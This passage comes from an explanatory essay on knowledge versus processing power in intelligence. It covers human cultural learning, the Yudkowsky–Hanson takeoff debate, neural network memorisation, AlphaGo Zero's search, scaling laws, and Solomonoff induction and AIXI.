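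Humans also get most of their knowledge from others. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our species owes its dominance less to individual brainpower than to know-how accumulated over many generations. He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but did not prepare it safely. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

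If culture explains most of the human advantage, young children should be better than apes mainly at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took the same tests, which lasted three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

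| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, but the chimpanzees did better at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children did better at judging causes before acting. The children did much better on the social tasks. But the experimenter was always a human, which probably helped the children to some extent, even though the apes had grown up around people.

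Later results with other animals make the physical scores harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either general intelligence differs very little among these species, or the tests are too easy to detect the difference. The original experiment is therefore better evidence that children have special social skills than that they lack a general advantage.

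### A small change in the brain

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from human evolution. *Why AI may not foom* quotes his observation that human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yet humans build things that chimpanzees cannot. Evolution also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concludes that better brain designs did not become drastically harder to find as intelligence rose, and that modest improvements in an AI's design might also produce very large gains.

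*Why AI may not foom* objects that he compares chimpanzees with educated modern people. Hunter-gatherers had essentially the same brains as we do but did not build computers, so much of the gap must come from accumulated knowledge. The brain must still explain some of it, because chimpanzees that grow up among people don't become engineers. Some change in the brain made it possible to absorb and extend a culture, and even if that change was small, its effects were enormous.

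Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, since these did little for their survival. So it is unsurprising that simple changes could make an ape much better at them. Once these abilities became useful, evolution started to select for them and progress looked sudden. Humans have a much smaller lead on tasks that chimpanzees did evolve to perform.

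AI companies, by contrast, have always selected their systems for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and make more continuous progress. A jump like the one from apes to humans would require some valuable ability that developers had neglected. Language models already absorb human culture, so that is no longer a candidate. Learning continuously from experience might be one, but companies are working hard on that too. This makes Christiano's argument stronger for AI than Yudkowsky's analogy with apes.

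### Content or architecture

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about these questions at length in 2008, on the blog they then shared. Hanson thought that most of a mind's power lies in its *content*, a vast number of small and mostly unremarkable pieces of knowledge and skill. For this reason he wrote approvingly of Cyc, and he agreed with Lenat that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought that a mind's power lies mainly in its *architecture*, the basic design that lets it acquire content, and that a few deep insights might be enough to get the design right.

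If Hanson is right, sudden gains are unlikely because no single project can assemble all the content by itself. Companies will buy, copy and trade content, and the whole industry will advance together. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that AI will gradually speed up economic growth until the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Even at that speed, no one machine would get far ahead of the others. If Yudkowsky is right, one team could find a missing insight, and its system could then acquire content at computer speed and overtake everyone else before they could react.

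Early evidence from games favoured Yudkowsky. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games or the strategy people had developed over centuries. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that a tool for one narrow task provides little evidence about general intelligence. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can generate unlimited practice games and the winner is always clear.

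Language models partly support each side. As Yudkowsky would expect, one fairly simple design, the transformer, learns law, chemistry and programming, and acquires more content in months than Cyc's staff entered in forty years. But the transformer did not give its inventors at Google a decisive lead. Competitors adopted it within a year or two, and the models became powerful only as companies spent far more on text and computation. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's improvement in algorithms largely to many small changes that add up, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer.

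Hanson has been more accurate about how progress spreads, and Yudkowsky about how simple the basic design can be. In 2008, neither gave enough weight to the cost of training. That cost makes a sudden leap by a small team less likely, but a large company that found a much cheaper training method could still make one.

### How much a neural network knows

Cyc's staff could count its statements, but researchers can't count a neural network's knowledge this way because it is spread over the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. They instead measure the network's capacity by training it on information whose size they know exactly. For example, a model that has learned a birthday chosen at random from 365 days has stored about 8.5 bits.

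In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers, trained models of many sizes on them, and used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits the models had learned. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the factual content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

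John Morris and colleagues reported a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained hundreds of models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising. As the data increased, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8. The two estimates measure different things, which probably explains part of the gap. A model trained on the biographies must connect each fact to the right person, while a model trained on random strings only has to continue them.

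A language model can store only a tiny part of its training text. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model stores 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 500 tokens, so it has to keep patterns that recur across many texts and discard most of the details.

Facts are also the first thing a model loses when it is shrunk. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Tian Jin and colleagues deleted growing shares of the parameters from trained models. Recall of facts deteriorated noticeably once they had removed more than about 30%, but the models could still use information in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%.

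### A small core that looks things up

In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed building on this difference with a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for ability. It might not store the date when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look the date up. In an interview that October with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that too much memorised knowledge may even hold models back, because they rely on recall when they should be reasoning.

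The size of such a core matters for forecasts of rapid gains. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a core with a billion parameters needs about a thousandth as much computation as a model that uses a trillion. The same computers could run a thousand times as many copies. Improvements to the core would also take less computation to test, which would bring AI research closer to what Yudkowsky imagined.

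Some results from 2025 suggest that reasoning and stored facts can be partly separated. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the components of a model's parameters that matter for only a few inputs. The edited models lost most of their ability to recite training text but did about as well as before on tests of logical reasoning. They got worse at recalling facts without a source, and also at arithmetic. These models apparently did sums partly from memory, so the method did not cleanly separate facts from reasoning.

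In *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories*, Hadi Pouransari and colleagues at Apple tried to build the separation in from the start. They gave a model with 160 million parameters access to a much larger bank of learned memories, from which it fetched 18 million parameters relevant to each text. It performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The fetched memories are still learned parameters, so this result is weaker support for a core that consults ordinary documents.

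The Chinese company Weibo released an even smaller model, VibeThinker, in November 2025. It has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 80% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. DeepSeek's R1, with more than 400 times as many parameters, had scored about the same. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker scored 47% and R1 about 72%.

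A search engine might not close that gap. GPQA uses questions chosen to be hard to look up, and skilled people from other fields answered only 34% of them correctly with full web access and more than half an hour per question. Like the medical student with the textbooks, they could find the facts but did not know enough to tell which ones mattered.

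## Intelligence as a combination of the two

Intelligence may need both knowledge and processing power if neither is enough alone. Skilled people with a search engine still answered most GPQA questions incorrectly, and a dog's mind running a thousand times faster would still be a dog's mind. A forecaster then has to know how the two combine, because processing power might grow a thousandfold while knowledge barely changes.

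### A table and a blind search

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that has knowledge and does almost no thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types its next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

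The table would be impossibly large. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which allows 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted more carefully. If each message has at most 500 characters and consists mostly of common words, there are about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible opening messages. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> Planck volumes, which are far smaller than any known particle, so it has no room even for the replies to the first message. Fifty exchanges would require about 10<sup>18,350</sup> entries. (McDermott writes 10<sup>17,500</sup>, but his own factors give the larger number.)

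Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. McDermott instead objects that someone could fill in the table automatically by running a program that simulates a human mind on every possible conversation and saving the answers. The table would then be a faster version of that program, and if the program was intelligent, it is not obvious that the table is unintelligent. Whoever is right, the thinking took place before the conversation started, and the table stores the results of that computation.

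The other extreme is a program that knows only the rules and tries every sequence of moves. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. A board of nine by nine cells can fill up in 81! orders, or about 6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. If the supercomputer LineShine could check one order per operation, it would need about 10<sup>95</sup> years. Remembering positions it had already analysed would save most of that time, because each cell is empty or holds one of two colours, so there are at most 3<sup>81</sup> positions. Checking them all would still take about six trillion years, and no memory could hold them.

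But in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones took just under three hours on one graphics card to train a neural network to play nearly perfectly on this board. The network had learned which moves were worth examining. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the main task of intelligence was to prevent searches from growing exponentially. Block doubts that this works as a definition, because human thinking may only postpone that growth long enough to solve everyday problems.

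### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided human intelligence in a similar way in the 1940s. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as working out the next shape in a sequence. *Crystallised intelligence* is learned knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary or arithmetic. Fluid ability usually peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while vocabulary and general knowledge often keep growing into a person's sixties. An experienced lawyer may therefore do worse than a student on puzzles and still give much better legal advice.

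Cattell also proposed that people *invest* fluid ability in learning. In the simplest version, the amount someone learns each year is their fluid ability multiplied by their time and opportunity to learn. A student who learns 20% faster than a classmate will be two years ahead after ten years of the same schooling. Long-term studies give this theory mixed support, partly because existing knowledge also makes new knowledge easier to acquire.

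Fluid intelligence differs from processing power. Tests of fluid intelligence measure how well someone reasons, which depends on their methods as well as their speed. The idea of investment applies better to AI, because training a neural network also uses computation to produce lasting knowledge.

### Search and judgement in Go

In the Go program AlphaGo Zero, knowledge and processing power can be measured separately. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores the more probable moves and uses the network's estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports the program's rating with the search and without it, when it played the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

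| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, similar to Zero but with human data | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the full program should win more than 200,000 games against its own network without search for each one it loses, though nobody has tested such a one-sided match. Good judgement can evidently replace a lot of search, since the network without any search was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors.

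Search cannot replace judgement in the same way. At the start of training, AlphaGo Zero already examined 1,600 continuations per move, but it played randomly because its network's parameters were random.

The program improved because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone. Training adjusted the network to predict those choices and the eventual winner, and the better network made the next search stronger. This is investment in Cattell's sense, because each round turned computation into knowledge.

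### Trading training for thinking

Jones measured how far more training can reduce the computation a network needs during play. He trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes and had 2,800 saved versions of them play each other. On the nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. For a given network, more search eventually stopped helping.

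The near-equality surprised Jones, who had expected play to need much less computation than training, because play only requires finding a good move in one position, whereas training must prepare the network for every position it might meet. But training happens once, while the computation during play is repeated at every move. At the rate Jones found, increasing training tenfold reduces total computation if the program would otherwise use more than about ten times its original training computation on play.

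Language models may have a similar exchange rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best models at different levels of training computation. To reach 70% on GPQA, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the paper reports 10<sup>1.4</sup>, or 25 times. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in design, and larger models use more computation per token.

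### Extra reasoning time

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use more computation on a question. A model can write a longer chain, produce many complete answers and choose among them, or search through partial answers.

The second method is the simplest illustration of why knowledge still matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a reliable checker can recognise a right answer, a hundred attempts will include at least one 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always will. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts will include one only 0.1% of the time. Without a checker, the model can choose its most common answer, but more attempts only make it more likely to settle on the answer it tends to give most often,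 whether or not that answer is right.

In 2025, *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reported that extra thinking helped less as tasks became more complex. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that many tests had stopped too early. Their team at the UK's AI Security Institute tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, mostly with ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics and expert knowledge, and less on some other benchmarks. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks. So better-trained models often get more out of extra thinking, which suggests that the two inputs complement each other.

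More tokens are less useful when a model starts with the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents whose task was to train other models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the agents made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, they used extra tokens to refine their first strategy and did not find a better one.

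Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with a lot. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The researchers had not set the length of those answers, so R1 may have written more because it was already confused. When they set the reasoning budget, R1's decline disappeared, but Opus 4's did not. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

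Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, attribute many other reported declines in accuracy to changes in which problems remain unfinished. Models finish easy problems first, so accuracy among the unfinished ones can fall even if no answer gets worse. In one small model, accuracy among unfinished problems fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The loss of the easier problems lowered it by 16.8 points, while improved answers to the problems the model was still working on raised it by 8.5.

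Zhou and colleagues also let the model keep reasoning in 379 cases where it already had the right answer. Accuracy dropped by 3.6 points, and a few problems caused most of the loss. Stopping every chain at the best possible moment would have raised overall accuracy by only about two points. In another test, they inserted a false correction into the reasoning. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% when it could keep reasoning. These were small models working on mathematics, where they can check their own steps. Extra reasoning might help less where a model can't tell that it has made a mistake.

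### Growing one input at a time

The best-known formula for combining two inputs to a language model comes from DeepMind. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, and used the results to design one called Chinchilla. Their formula predicts a model's *loss*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

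*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data, because the next word isn't always predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data.

The original numbers were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

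*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

Under the corrected formula, the optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70. The table starts with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*.

| Change | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Training computation |
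|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 1 |
| Model × 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.356 | 2.205 | 1,000 |
| Data × 1,000 | 0.357 | 0.028 | 2.203 | 1,000 |
| Both × 31.6 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 | 1,000 |
| Both × 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 | 1,000,000 |

Enlarging only the model removes less than half of the avoidable loss, and even an infinitely large model could not remove the part caused by limited data. Using the same computation to increase both model size and training data removes about 70% of the avoidable loss.

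The thousandfold larger model would in practice probably do worse than the table shows. It would have only one token for every 50 parameters, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five runs with very little data because their losses were unexpectedly high. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a more general problem in 538 training runs. The Chinchilla formula assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model, but larger models actually benefited more. They therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*:

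*L* = (*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> + *E*

On Meta's training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. The data still set a floor, which is now (*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> + *E*.

*N* and *D* are only proxies for processing capacity and knowledge. More parameters mean more operations per token but also more room to store facts, and learning from more text takes more processing as well as adding knowledge. The formula leaves out reasoning time, and a lower loss does not translate directly into skill at any particular task.

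### How easily one input replaces the other

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to describe how inputs combine. Suppose output *Y* depends on processing power *P* and knowledge *K*. The exchange rate between them is the amount of knowledge that can replace one unit of processing power without changing *Y*. As processing power becomes more plentiful relative to knowledge, each unit usually replaces less knowledge. σ is the percentage change in the ratio *K*/*P* for a 1% change in this exchange rate. The inputs are easy to swap when σ is high, because the exchange rate hardly moves as the ratio changes, but when σ is low, extra units of the plentiful input soon add almost nothing to output.

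A standard formula keeps σ constant:

*Y* = (½*P*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*K*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,  with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Simple addition (ρ = 1) and multiplication (ρ approaching 0) are special cases. If both inputs start at 1 and grow a thousandfold, output grows a thousandfold for every σ. The results are very different if only processing power grows.

| How the inputs combine | σ | Output after *P* × 1,000 | Output if *P* is unlimited |
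|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, ½*P* + ½*K* | infinite | 500 | unlimited |
| Constant elasticity | 2 | 266 | unlimited |
| Multiplicative, √(*PK*) | 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| Constant elasticity | 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| Constant elasticity | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The scarcer input decides | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, output always has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be high. Output could still grow more than 500-fold at σ = 0.9, but could only double at σ = 0.5. Showing that knowledge is a bottleneck is therefore not enough to show that progress will stop soon.

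Jones's results fit the multiplicative case over much of the range he measured, because each tenfold increase in training replaced the same multiple of computation during play. Elsewhere, extra search or extra training stopped helping. The Chinchilla formula adds penalties for limited parameters and limited data, rather than the contributions of each. With both exponents near 0.35, its curves of equal loss have an elasticity of about 1/(1 + 0.35), or 0.74, so parameters and data replace each other only partly. These elasticities are for playing a game and predicting text, and the figure for AI research could be quite different.

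The table also holds knowledge fixed. But AlphaGo Zero used processing power to produce its own knowledge, and language models can generate reasoning to train later models. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of AI benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper, though he could not tell whether companies' models were already improving each other in this way. Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and real-world interaction may make up for a shortage of good text. This should work best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In medicine, a model can quickly propose many treatments, but people still have to test whether they work.

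### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton used the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that hand-built knowledge helped programs in each field at first, but held them back once more computation became available. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could make use of unlimited computation. Because he included learning, he was not claiming that machines can do without knowledge, but that we should let them acquire it themselves.

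AlphaGo Zero's results support him on this point. It beat AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-chosen features of the board, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. That network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

The usual reply to Sutton is that much of the progress he credits to computation came from better *priors*, the assumptions built into a system before it learns anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people design the structure of the networks that recognise images. These networks treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears, so they don't have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each part of the picture.

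AlphaGo Zero supports this reply too. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games. Using a residual network, a design that makes deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network to predict both moves and winning chances added about 600 more. Together these changes added over half as many Elo points as the entire search. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee while using four specialised processors to AlphaGo Lee's 48, so greater computing power during the match cannot explain its victory.

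Sutton could fairly answer that a residual network contains no knowledge of Go and is the kind of general method he recommends. The evidence favours finding better ways to learn over building in human opinions about the task. But faster processors do not produce better learning methods by themselves. Researchers had to invent them and then use computation to test which ones worked.

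## Universal prediction, the AIXI agent and the Legg–Hutter measure

AlphaGo Zero's learning method came from years of trial and error, and its success does not show how much better a learning method could be. One way to find out is to ask what the best possible learner would do with its evidence, ignoring how much computation it would need. Solomonoff answered this question for prediction in 1964. In 2000, Hutter extended the answer to agents that act, and he and Legg later turned the result into a measure of intelligence.

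### Weighing every program

Intelligence tests often ask people to continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the rule 2*k*. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the rule 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and continues with 58. Both rules fit the four numbers perfectly, but people prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

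Solomonoff made this preference exact. Suppose someone writes a program for a universal Turing machine by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance of writing one particular program of ℓ bits is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. The *universal prior* of a string *x* is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

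No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The probability that the next bit after *x* is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), with a small correction for programs that stop printing after *x*.

Short programs dominate the sum, so *M*(*x*) is roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup>, where *K*(*x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. But every program that fits the evidence keeps some weight, however long it is, so the rule that continues with 58 would dominate if the next number were 58.

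Solomonoff induction also works for noisy sequences such as the daily weather. Each hypothesis μ is then a program that calculates probabilities for the next bit, and its weight is 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>. The two definitions are equivalent.

### A mixture of three programs

The universal prior covers infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how the weights change. Program A is two bits long and prints 1 forever. Program B is four bits long and repeats 110. Program C is five bits long and gives each bit a probability of one half. These lengths are made up, and real programs would be longer. The starting weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, or 73%, 18% and 9% after scaling them to add up to 100%.

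Whenever a bit arrives, one multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the bit, then rescales the weights. If the true sequence is 110110…, the weights change as follows.

| Bits so far | A: all 1s | B: 110 repeated | C: fair coin | Next bit | Probability the mixture gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 1 | 95.5% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% | 1 | 97.6% |
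| 11 | 78.0% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 0 | 20.7% |
| 110 | 0 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 1 | 97.1% |
| 1101 | 0 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 1 | 98.5% |
| 11011 | 0 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0 | 99.2% |

The third bit eliminates A, which had given it zero probability. No bit contradicts C, but each one halves C's weight relative to B, because C gives a probability of one half to a bit that B predicts with certainty. The mixture makes one bad prediction and then settles on the right program. If the bits had come from a real coin, they would soon have eliminated A and B, and the mixture would have given each later bit a probability of 50%.

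### How many mistakes the predictor makes

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error. Let μ be the true source of the bits, which gives the next bit a certain probability of being 1. Take the difference between this probability and the one from the universal prior, square it, and add up the expected squares over the whole infinite sequence. If μ is computable, the total is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · *K*(μ)

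apart from a small constant. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a short proof for sequences without randomness. Let *a* be the probability the predictor gave to a bit that actually came. Multiplying these probabilities for all the bits gives the prior probability of the whole sequence, which is at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, because the shortest program for the sequence contributes that much by itself. For any *a* between 0 and 1, (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup> is at most −½ ln *a*. Adding up these inequalities gives at most −½ ln 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, which is the limit above.

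In the example, B has four bits, so the limit is 1.39. The actual total is about 0.63, and nearly all of it comes from the third bit.

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the limit is about 35, so even in an infinite sequence the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500. If the source involves no chance and the predictor always guesses the more likely bit, it can make no more than about 100 wrong guesses, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining weight and the true program's share of 2<sup>−100</sup> always remains.

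This limit does not determine when the mistakes happen. A short program can print a million 0s followed by endless 1s, and just before the change the predictor would be almost certain of another 0. The limit is also useless for a record of a million coin flips if we treat that exact record as the source, since its complexity is about a million bits. But if the source is the coin, its complexity is tiny, and the predictor soon learns to give heads a 50% chance, though it still guesses wrong half the time because no predictor can do better.

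Nature might not be computable, in which case Solomonoff's limit would not apply. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a guarantee that holds even then. A predictor's total surprise is the sum of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. On any sequence, the universal mixture's total surprise exceeds that of any computable predictor in the mixture by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is −log<sub>2</sub> of the predictor's starting weight, which is four bits for program B.

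Sterkenburg doubts that these guarantees justify Occam's razor. The guarantees hold because every hypothesis starts with some weight, and a mixture that favoured complicated hypotheses could have similar ones. The preference for short programs determines which sequences the predictor learns quickly. This is an advantage only if the sequences we encounter have short programs.

### From predicting to acting

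An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. Hutter therefore describes a repeating cycle in which the agent acts and the environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. The agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased towards heads, a good agent learns this after a while and switches to guessing two.

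AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for any such environment. It combines Solomonoff's predictor with a plan for the rest of the agent's life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

*a*ₖ = arg max<sub>*a*ₖ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₖ*r*ₖ</sub> … max<sub>*a*ₘ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₘ*r*ₘ</sub> [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ<sub>*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

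Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current cycle, *m* is the final one, and *U* is a universal machine. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> | The weight of one possible environment, a program *q* that takes actions and returns observations and rewards |
| Σ over *q* | Adds the weights of all programs that fit both the actual past and one imagined future; programs that contradict the past drop out |
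| *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ | The total reward in that imagined future |
| Σ over each *o* and *r* | Averages over everything the environment might return |
| max over each later *a* | Assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action in every later cycle, using what it has observed by then |
| arg max over *a*ₖ | Selects the action that now leads to the highest average |

The alternation of max and Σ resembles the way a chess program looks ahead, alternating its own best move with the opponent's best reply. AIXI uses a weighted average of the environment's possible replies in place of the opponent's best reply.

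### Exploring without a rule for it

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to choose between an action that has worked and one that might work better. Designers of practical learning programs often add a reward for novelty or make the program sometimes act at random. The AIXI equation contains neither, but AIXI still explores when new information is likely to lead to more reward later.

Suppose AIXI has two pulls left on a machine with two levers. The left lever always pays 0.4. Only two programs fit the history so far. The right lever always pays nothing in one program and always pays 1 in the other, which is one bit longer. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the right lever has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that pays 1. A single pull of it pays 0.33 on average, less than the left lever.

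| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 |
| Left, then right | 0.4 + 0.33 = 0.73 |
| Right, then right again if it paid, otherwise left | ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.93 |

AIXI pulls the right lever first, although it expects less reward from that pull. The information it gains is worth the loss because it can use it on the second pull. With only one pull remaining, it would choose the left lever.

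How much AIXI explores depends on how many pulls are left and on the prior. If the left lever paid 0.6, trying the right one would be worth it with four pulls left but not with two. If the program with the generous right lever were ten bits longer than the other instead of one, its probability would be 1 in 1,025. With the left lever paying 0.4, AIXI would then try the right one only if it had at least 683 pulls left. With fewer, it would never find out whether the unlikely program was the true one.

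### One score for every agent

After reviewing many definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter condensed them into the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure turns this phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

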